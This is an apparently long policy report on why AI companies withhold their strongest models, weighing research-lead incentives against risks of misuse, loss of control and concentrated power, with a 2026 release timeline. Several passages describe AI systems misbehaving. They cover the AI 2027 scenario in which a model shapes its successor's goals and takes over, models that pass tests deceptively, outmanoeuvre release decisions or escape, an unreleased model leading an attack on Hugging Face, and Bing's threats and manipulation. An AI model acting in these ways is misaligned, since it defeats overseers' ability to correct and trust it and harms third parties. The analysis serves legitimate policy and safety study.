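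A company can sell a model and use it for research at the same time, so the model's usefulness in research is a reason to withhold it only if release would weaken the company's position in research. Release can do so because serving customers uses chips that could be running experiments, and because rivals' researchers get the same help from the model as the company's own.

Suppose a company's new model speeds up its research, so that the next model arrives sooner. Selling access to the new model would speed up its rivals' research too, so the company would extend its lead by keeping the model to itself.

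The table below illustrates this for a company that starts six months ahead, with the lead measured in months of research at the ordinary pace. It assumes that rivals have no comparable model and that a release would help them as much as it helps the company. If the model makes research s times as fast, a company that releases it will have a lead 12 × (s − 1) months smaller after a year than if it had kept the model to itself.

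| Research speed with the model | Lead after a year if kept internal | Lead after a year if released | Lead given up by releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 7.2 months | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 times | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 30 months | 6 months | 24 months |

The lead a company could gain by keeping its best model to itself grows as models become more useful, but sales may not grow as well. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI found better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions older models already answered well. Programmers do notice the improvements. Still, if each new model adds less to sales and more to research, exclusive use will eventually be worth more than release.

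In the earlier example of a company with $50 billion in annual sales, withholding a model for six months cost $2.5 billion if no rival could beat the company's previous model. If research ran at 1.5 times the ordinary pace during those six months, the company would add three months to its lead, at about $0.8 billion per month gained. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about $4.5 billion a month, so a company spending on that scale might consider $0.8 billion a good price for an extra month's lead.

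A company gains almost nothing by withholding its best model if a rival already has an equally good one, because releasing its own would give that rival little it lacks.

### The case that researchers made in 2025

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, that companies might increasingly keep their most advanced systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems were in use. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers an AI company has. If a model could expand a staff of hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, the company might value the resulting progress far more than the income from selling access. Stix and colleagues also expected companies to share less information about their best systems, to keep competitors from using the systems or the knowledge behind them.

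Stix and colleagues base part of this case on a "winner takes all" market, a phrase they use for two different ideas. The first is that a leading company can serve a huge market cheaply, since they cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per question to run. That is a reason to sell as widely as possible. The second is that the first company to reach AGI could gain an advantage its competitors would never overcome. Only the second idea gives a company a reason to withhold its model, and nobody has yet been in a position to test it.

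The report's early examples are also weak evidence of hoarding. OpenAI had its voice-copying system, Voice Engine, for more than a year before making it available to outsiders, but the report describes this as caution. Meta used TestGen-LLM only on its own platforms, but that tool is too specialised to be good evidence about frontier models. The report also cites an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. This shows that a company can keep a strong model to itself, but not that Anthropic did so to protect its research.

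Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, put the competitive argument more bluntly: "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and Acharya studies AI policy. They pointed to an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months. They also cited Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that only Google's staff could use. Google trained it on its own private data, which suggests another reason to keep some models internal, because a model trained on a company's secrets might reveal them to customers.

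Delaney and Acharya saw some benefit in the delay before a release. They proposed using those months as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers had access to it.

### How AI 2027 times its releases

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates this argument with a dated timeline. In early 2026 a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, releases Agent-1 because competitors' public models have caught up with its previous one. In January 2027 OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal, where it triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. By March OpenBrain is using Agent-3.

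The public has no access to these newer models until July 2027, when competitors release systems nearly as capable as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version of Agent-3. By September it has Agent-4, which speeds up its algorithmic progress about fiftyfold, and it keeps that model internal too.

OpenBrain keeps releasing models throughout the scenario, but the public never gets Agent-2 and receives a weakened Agent-3 four months late. Each release comes when competitors get close, which fits the commercial incentives described above. The scenario is informed speculation and can't show that real companies will behave this way. But Mowshowitz judges that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, so the conditions that make OpenBrain withhold its models could arrive earlier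 than in the scenario.

### Why the gap can widen when the delay does not

Suppose a company's internal models improve by r points a year and each one reaches the public L years after the company starts using it. The best public model is then as good as the best internal model was L years ago, so

internal-public gap = r × L.

If models improve by 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag creates a gap of about 4.7 points, roughly the difference between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. If they improve three times as fast, the gap is 14 points, which is most of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra that took about 13 months.

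| Pace of internal progress | Gap with a 2-month lag | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 6-month lag | Lag that keeps the gap at 4.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 4 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | 4.4 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 2.1 months |
| 3 times as fast | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 1.3 months |

The middle row borrows METR's estimate for Anthropic, which used Anthropic's own version of the index, so the figures are only a rough guide.

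The gap between a company's internal and public models can widen even if the company isn't deliberately holding models back. If safety testing before a release takes four months and nobody finds a way to shorten it, faster research alone will widen the gap. Whether a wider gap makes AI more dangerous is a separate question.

The gap is less regular in practice than in the formula. It opens when the company finishes a model and narrows when it releases one. If the public version is weaker than the internal one, as Agent-3-mini is, the missing capability adds to the gap. A model the company never releases has no lag to put into the formula, but its capability still adds to the gap.

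Computing power matters too. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is loose, but a company that can run thousands of copies on one problem can do much more than a customer with the same model.

### How much AI contributes to research now

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of AI's share in its own research. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" when it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August it at least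 collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI helped, then a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Because both are Anthropic's own models, they may misunderstand the work in the same ways.

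The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also speeds up work it does not lead, but supervising and correcting Claude takes time.

OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

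Employees' own estimates are less reliable. Anthropic had reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI systems or with no AI and employees who worked four times as fast, including in their thinking and meetings. The post considers this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

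According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the polls behind the later twelvefold estimate very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into answering them. People also have to review code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

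For much of 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that AI had sped up progress much. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Mythos might be ahead of the trend by chance, or because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. It might also have been an unusually large model, in which case Anthropic had brought progress forward in a way it could not keep repeating. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

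METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before weakens those doubts, especially since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae adds that the benchmarks behind the estimate may overstate the gain because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. The estimate covers about one year at one company, and nobody has yet shown a lasting doubling in the pace of progress.

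Even a real doubling of research speed would not be enough on its own to make withholding a model worthwhile, because rivals have internal models too. Suppose Anthropic's model makes research 1.7 times as fast and a rival's makes it 1.5 times as fast. Giving the rival access to Anthropic's model would reduce Anthropic's lead by at most 2.4 months over a year, compared with 8.4 months if the rival had no internal model.

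Anthropic already keeps some of its research advantage from rivals by redacting parts of METR's report. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on both commercial and safety grounds. If Anthropic began to withhold models as well, it could give the same two reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mattered more.

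### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematics gives outsiders a rare chance to judge an unreleased model, because they can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that results without such proofs could contain errors.

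OpenAI claimed in September to have used the same model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a copy of a news agency report, states that the proof appears correct to mathematicians but that they have not fully vetted it.

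ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on the problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had followed a route that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already taking with commercial AI tools. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. If Buckmaster is right, computing power and human ideas account for some of the achievement, and the gap between the unreleased model and the public ones may be smaller than the result suggests.

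In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The company did not then expect the same methods to lead to a proof. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Alpöge claimed to have proved the hypothesis with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credited Claude with the crucial steps and admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

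Alpöge published only the Lean version, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof has no unfinished steps or added assumptions. An independent project began checking the files on the day of the announcement, but had not finished when International Business Times published *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge also did not identify the version of Claude in the announcement, so even a correct proof would not by itself show what Anthropic's unreleased models can do.

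These results suggest that a company can win prestige from a model without giving rivals access to it. They are weaker evidence that the model would greatly speed up AI research. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power, but researchers have to test a new training method in experiments that take time and chips. A model could therefore be far ahead in mathematics and still speed up its developer's research only modestly.

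### Why secrecy may not pay

A company that withholds a model also has to keep it secret. Delaney and Acharya weaken their own competitive argument by giving several examples of security lapses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Thieves also have more to gain from an unreleased model if it is far ahead of the public ones. If a rival stole it, the company would lose its lead after giving up the sales it could have made by releasing the model.

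A rumour of progress can be enough to prompt competitors to work on the same problem. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that other researchers were close to solving it. Likewise, a rival who learns that a new training method works can justify spending much more on finding it, even without knowing the details.

Employees may also speak out if they think their company is hiding something dangerous. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". But such warnings give rivals little technical help. Mowshowitz notes that people inside the companies had been warning of rapid progress for some time, yet METR's team did not expect the acceleration it found. A company could probably keep the details of a method private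 for several months, and that is long enough to matter because a record score lasts only about six weeks.

Internal use also has diminishing returns. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If people already struggle to review the agents' work, another 10,000 agents may add little, and the company would do better to use the chips needed to run them to serve customers instead.

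Customers who use a company's models help pay for its research. If withholding a model reduced Anthropic's revenue by a tenth for a year, the loss would equal about five weeks of the payments it owes over the next twelve months, which are mostly for computing. A company that had to cut back on chips as a result could slow the research it was trying to protect.

A company can keep much of its research lead and still earn much of the sales revenue by using a new model internally for a few months, then selling a weaker version when a rival gets close. It loses some sales during the delay and some of its lead after the release. Keeping the model entirely to itself is better for the company only if customers keep buying its older models for as long as it withholds the new one.

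## Whether withholding a model lowers the danger

A company that keeps its best model for its own research can also say it is protecting the public, and it may be right, since withholding a model makes some kinds of harm less likely. But the company still uses the model itself, and some of the people most worried about AI think the greatest danger comes from that internal use.

### The case for withholding

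Fewer people can misuse a model if fewer people have it. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Huxiu. If one person in ten million would try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, about 120 of those users would try. A group of 10,000 people would have only a one in a thousand chance of including such a person, before any vetting. Safeguards help, but if they stopped 99% of the 120, about one would still get through.

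A delay can also give defenders a head start. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland's CPPPE, says Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 to give defenders this lead before less responsible groups had an equivalent model.

The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model from anyone. If defenders repair half of the remaining security flaws every two months, an eighth of the flaws are left after six months. On the estimate used earlier, open-weight developers would also need about six months to match a model that is two months ahead of anything public. Withholding the model for longer would gain defenders little. The head start could also end without anyone noticing if thieves took the model's weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal them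 from a leading American company.

Withholding a model also gives rivals less help with their research. This serves the company's commercial interests, but it may also leave more time for safety work. A commenter called carado, in an online discussion of AI risk, thought researchers would have more time to solve alignment if companies kept their models internal and the public thought less about AI.

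The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) supports a short delay at the end of development. He considers when to build superintelligence based only on how it would affect particular people, leaving aside the value of creating more people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In many versions of his models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause at that stage works best if nothing irreversible has already happened.

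### Why a check at release may come too late

*Beware delaying public deployment*, written in late June 2026, makes the opposing case. It mainly recommends that a company not delay a model's public release unless it also slows development and internal use. The post appeared on the AI Futures Project's secondary blog, which Reletter lists as the work of Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo. The author stressed that the views were personal and could easily change.

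The author is mainly concerned with an AI taking over for purposes no human has, or on behalf of one person or a small group. In the post's simplified account, a company uses a model internally to build a more capable successor, then releases that successor. If the successor has the goal of taking over and the ability to do so, it takes over. If not, the company uses it to build the next model, and the process repeats.

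In this account the catastrophe follows a public release, but testing a model just before release may be too late, because the company may already have a capable model with bad goals by then. A model that does AI research might write training tasks, grade answers and review code for its successor, which would give it many opportunities to influence the successor's goals.

The author illustrates this with the end of *AI 2027*. In late 2027 Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose goals differ from those its developers intended. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 doesn't kill humanity until 2030, but 2027 is when people lose their chance to prevent it.

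A company could in theory test such a model and refuse to release it, but the author doubts that this would work. The model might behave well in tests and outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. It would also be so useful that competition between companies or countries would create strong pressure to deploy it. Even if the company still refused, the model might escape or someone might steal it.

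The author also thinks the gap between internal and public models is itself harmful, because it leaves officials and voters unprepared and gives power to the few people who can use the strongest models. Outsiders also go without a tool that could help them do safety research or work out agreements with one another.

There is good evidence that a check at release is not enough on its own. METR has argued that safety frameworks focus too narrowly on testing before release and neglect internal use, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A few weeks after the AI Futures post appeared, a model that OpenAI had never intended to release led the attack on Hugging Face. But the claim that today's internal models determine their successors' goals is too strong, because it would require AI to do most of the research by itself, which METR did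 not find at Anthropic.

Releasing a model early is less certain to make its successor safer. Outsiders can influence the successor only if they get the current model before the successor is finished. Suppose a company takes six months to build a successor and releases the current model after two. Outsiders then have four months to find faults that matter for the successor. If research goes twice as fast, the company finishes in three months and outsiders have one. If the company also waited four months to release the current model, it would finish the successor before the public had seen the model that helped build it.

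Public use also reveals some faults better than others. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made threats and tried to manipulate users after its release. Bing did not hide this behaviour, but a model that can deceive its developers can probably deceive its customers too. The AI Futures author also accepts that a publicly released model needs less capability to take over than one kept inside a company. Early release is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the risk of losing control only while models are too weak to take over.

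### What the author concedes

The author accepts that withholding a model probably reduces misuse in the short term, once models pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse. Over the medium term, roughly one to five years, the effect is unclear, because releases also show people what the risks are and let more defenders prepare. The author thinks delays will probably make misuse worse in the long run. The most dangerous weapons may depend on technologies that future superintelligences invent. In that case, how well society has handled the transition to advanced AI will matter more than any particular defence against hackers or viruses.

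In June, the author thought Mythos-level models posed little risk of global catastrophe, and tentatively concluded that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The author also considers a stricter form of withholding, in which companies always keep public models well behind internal ones so that defenders have stronger AI than attackers. This might be the best policy against misuse, but it would be expensive and require discipline. If a company held back a year's progress, or 14 ECI points, and then abandoned the policy, the public would get a single jump nearly eight times the size of the average recent step.

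The author thinks the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research, which brings dangerous AI closer and reduces the leading company's advantage. The author still guesses that the benefits are greater, and suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. Such a block might also hinder outside safety researchers, because much of their work involves the same kind of experiments. That would remove one of the benefits the author expects from release.

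Delaying a release could also be a step towards delaying development. The author calls this "very possible" and asks people who support delays for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September OpenAI paused some training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic finished training three models between July and October without releasing any of them.

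The post applies the same reasoning to laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model, and the EU's AI Act sets conditions for putting such a model on the European market. Rules like these make release more burdensome, so companies may delay it and keep using the model internally. The author suspects that such policies do more harm than good, but is "far from confident".

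The post raises the same worry about making companies liable for harm, on the grounds that internal use causes no direct harm. The Hugging Face attack weakens this point, since an unreleased model directly harmed another company. Huxiu reports that Altman has since told Politico the industry will need new liability rules for what models do during training.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

A company can withhold a model while telling everyone what it can do, or it can conceal that the model exists. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Kokotajlo argued against concealment. By AGI he meant an AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected their leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, for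 fear of a public backlash, faster competition and attempts to shut them down, and to use it in the meantime to build stronger AIs.

Under those conditions, Kokotajlo expected only a few dozen people to judge whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. He thought this group would most likely end up with superhuman AI that it wrongly believed to be aligned. If the AI did follow instructions, the group could use it to take over the government. The group might also abuse its power in smaller ways, for example to avoid prosecution for its earlier reckless decisions.

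Kokotajlo had opposed openness because he expected it to intensify the race to AGI. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

This comparison is less convincing for competition between American companies, which probably spy on one another less than governments do. If a company publishes its internal test results, its rivals learn what is possible and can use the results to raise money. Employees who talk freely may reveal which methods work.

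Whether faster rivals make the world less safe depends on what the leading company would have done with its lead. Losing six months that it would have spent on safety work is a serious setback, but if it would have used them to build stronger models, the public gains more from openness than it loses. So far, the leading companies have had only small leads.

In some respects, companies have been less secretive than Kokotajlo feared. For example, Anthropic let METR study the progress of its unreleased models. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders still have to rely heavily on the company's judgment.

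### Altman's objection to a single laboratory

Altman objects to withholding because it concentrates power. In October 2026 he told Politico that he understood why some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the benefits, but he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Huxiu reports that he also fears very strict limits could leave AI in the hands of a few companies or even one superpower.

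Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) collects hostile responses to Altman's remark in the same interview that the world should accept some bad things. Adam Carlson, who runs a polling firm, complained that Altman had not said which bad things he meant. Altman did name hacks, scams and misuse, but he set no limit on how bad they could be short of a catastrophe. The people harmed may also be different from those who benefit.

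Altman was explaining how he differed from Anthropic, but Anthropic does not follow the arrangement he described. It sells access to its models, and a spokesperson told Politico that its proposed rules would apply only to frontier models. According to Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, Altman was also responding to technology advisers close to President Trump, who say that Anthropic's preferred rules would entrench large companies.

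Altman's argument is strong against one company keeping AI to itself permanently, but much weaker against a delay of a few months. Repeated delays can have a similar effect to permanent withholding, though. If a company finishes a new model every six months and keeps each one internal for six months, it always has a model that nobody else can use. OpenAI has had such an advantage. In the same interview, Altman said its best unreleased model was far stronger than the best internal model of any Chinese company.

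### How the answer differs by type of harm

The table below compares the effects of withholding a model while the company keeps using it internally. The entries are judgments based on the arguments above, not measurements.

| Type of harm | Effect over weeks or months | Effect over one to five years | What the effect mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Less danger if defenders have access | Unclear | How many defenders get the model before attackers have an equivalent |
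| Biological weapons | Less danger | Some benefit, until others have similar models | How well refusals work, and whether anyone publishes comparable weights |
| Loss of control | Little change | Probably more danger | How much the model does to build its successor |
| Concentration of power | Slightly more danger | More danger | The size of the internal-public gap and who else has access |

Biology probably favours attackers more than computer security does, since people can repair software faster than they can protect a population from a new disease. Even so, biology may not be the stronger reason to withhold a model. As the AI Futures piece points out, developers can more easily make a model refuse dangerous requests in biology than in cybersecurity without hurting defenders. In cybersecurity, a defender who wants to repair a flaw may ask the same question as an attacker who wants to exploit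 it.

A company worried about biological weapons can therefore often release a safeguarded version instead of withholding the model. A limited release is more useful for cybersecurity, because defenders can use abilities that the company would have to block for the general public. But if a model could enable an untrained person to start a pandemic, safeguards that stopped 99% of attempts would not be reliable enough, and the company should neither give the public access to that ability nor publish the weights.

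Limited release also has a weakness in cybersecurity, since the AI company chooses whom to protect. A large software firm may get early access while a small hospital does not. The hospital benefits if the firm repairs a program the hospital uses, but the hospital's own misconfigured systems stay vulnerable. When the model or an equivalent becomes public, attackers may find those configuration errors before the hospital does.

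A withheld model acts in fewer places, and fewer people give it access to their systems. This lowers the risk of losing control of a model that behaves badly without planning to, but it does little about a model that already runs in thousands of copies inside the company and works on its successor. The danger from concentrated power also grows with the delay. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters, but a company that builds several generations of models before the public gets the first could gain advantages that a later release would not undo.

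The benefits of withholding a model tend to come early, while the harms come later. If a company releases a model and criminals use it to shut down a power grid, people will blame the company within days. If society is less prepared three years later because the company withheld the model, few people will trace the problem back to that decision. Companies and officials therefore have a reason to give the short term too much weight.

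### Alternatives to delaying release alone

The most direct answer to the AI Futures argument is to delay internal use as well. The model would then not reach criminals or help build its successor. The author adds that some models may be too dangerous even to train, because they could escape or persuade people to deploy them. But a company that stopped using its best model would lose sales and the model's help with research, and outsiders would struggle to check that it had stopped. Few companies would do this alone, which is one reason some people propose limiting training across the industry.

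A company could also reverse the usual order and release a model before using it for AI research. The AI Futures author prefers this for models that can automate all or nearly all of that research. Outsiders could then study the model before it influenced its successor. A company might reply that it needs to use the model internally to find out whether it is aligned. The author thinks this objection has some merit but would rather the model first be used where less is at stake than in AI research.

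Companies would probably resist this order. Rivals could use the new model for AI research before its own developer did, unless safeguards prevented them. This order would also suit only a model that was much better at research than earlier ones but not much more dangerous in criminals' hands. Such models may be rare, since programming skill is useful for both AI research and hacking.

A company could also give the model only to outside researchers. In 2025 Kokotajlo proposed that companies give at least 10,000 of them monitored access to every model still in internal use. Companies would also publish their internal test results and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe), and let their own staff criticise it in public. He thought this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, and accepted that some bad actors would learn things sooner.

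This plan would expose the model to fewer than one person for every 100,000 who use ChatGPT each week, so it would add little misuse. But the AI Futures post of 2026 estimates that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one. That is plausible for society's adaptation to AI, because banks and schools would still have no experience with the model. The plan would also only partly guard against concentrated power, since outsiders would know what the company had but could not use it for their own purposes.

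Researchers with good access might be better than the public at finding hidden misalignment. They can run controlled experiments, and a company could let them study the model without the safeguards that customers get. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, described behaviour that ordinary customers would probably never have seen.

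## How the strongest models of 2026 were released or withheld

In 2026, AI companies gave some of their strongest models only to chosen partners, sold others in a restricted form, and withheld at least two altogether. The companies considered most of these models dangerous in some way, so 2026 is a better guide to releases near AGI than earlier years, when their models posed less risk.

For comparison, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. It spent roughly six of those months making the model safer.

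The table below shows which of the strongest models had been released or withheld as of late November 2026. A release to paying customers counts as general if the company does not vet each customer individually. A dash means the date or detail is uncertain.

| Model | First internal use | First outside access | General release | What the public version lacked | Who caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
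| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | Early April, Project Glasswing partners | Never | Everything | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | — | Before 9 June, early-access customers | 9 June, Fable 5 only | Help with risky cyber, biology and chemistry work, with copying the model and with building frontier AI | US government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | — | — | July | — | US government |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | — | — | 1 September, Fable 5.1 only | Certain cyber and biology tasks | No known delay |
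| GPT-6 Astra | By early August | 3 September, selected organisations | Within days | Advanced cyber use | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By early September | None known | Never | Everything | OpenAI |
| Meta's delayed Muse model | — | — | — | — | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | — | 30 September, vetted partners and testers | 13 October | — | Google |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | — | Before 9 November, early testers | 9 November, Fable 5.2 only | Most cyber tasks, some biology | No known delay |
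| GPT-6.2 Astra | — | Before 17 November, early testers | 17 November | Less restricted cyber help | OpenAI |

The column for first internal use is mostly empty because companies rarely disclose when their own staff started using a model, although they announce when customers get it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on internal deployment but doesn't give a start date. Without that date, outsiders can't calculate the lag between internal use and release.

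### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February. About six weeks later it announced the model and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them harden their software against AI cyberattacks. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* lists Apple and Nvidia among the partners.

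Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners and purpose, so it could learn how well Mythos found flaws in large software products, but little about what millions of people would do with the model. Glasswing was therefore useful for defence but a poor substitute for the learning that OpenAI says comes from public release.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview itself to the public. In late June the AI Futures post listed the model as unreleased after four months, although Anthropic had launched a public model with many of the same capabilities on 9 June. The four-month figure is fair for that particular model, but less fair as a measure of how far behind the public was.

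### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public model, alongside Claude Mythos 5, and describes the two as the same underlying model. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Mythos 5 went first to selected Glasswing partners, while anyone with a suitable paid plan could use Fable 5.

The difference is in how risky requests are handled. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. If a classifier flags a request on Anthropic's website or apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. In the API, the system blocks flagged requests by default. Anthropic says more than 95% of sessions are unaffected. Security engineers, however, could run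 into the restriction every day.

Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier language models. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models first described a different kind of safeguard for this work. By 11 June, Anthropic had revised the card so that these requests also fall back to an Opus model. The restriction helps protect the company's research lead, since its own researchers can presumably use the model without it.

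US export controls also held up Fable's deployment in June. Even so, Anthropic used the two-version arrangement again in September and November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again describes one model with different levels of safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Fable's extra safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 came twelve weeks after Fable 5, and 5.2 followed ten weeks later.

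Over those five months, Anthropic loosened the arrangement by making the public version less likely to refuse harmless work and opening the less restricted version to more organisations. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had at first picked the partners for the less restricted version, but by November organisations could apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* confirms that only approved organisations get Mythos 5.2.

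Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Fable 5.2, the publicly available model, still blocks most cybersecurity tasks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". On this account, Anthropic can release the model because it has restricted some of what the model can do. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should not release a stronger model if the safeguards don't work well enough on it.

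Anthropic's share offering may also have influenced the release of Fable 5.2. Anthropic released the model on 9 November and, according to its *Announcements*, began presenting the offering to investors the next day. A new flagship model could have helped attract investors, but the dates don't prove that the offering influenced the release.

### How OpenAI released one Astra model and scrapped the next

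The AI Futures post reports that the US government restricted the public deployment of GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself slowed the release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing after finding that the model's cyber capabilities could reach "Critical," the highest level in its safety framework.

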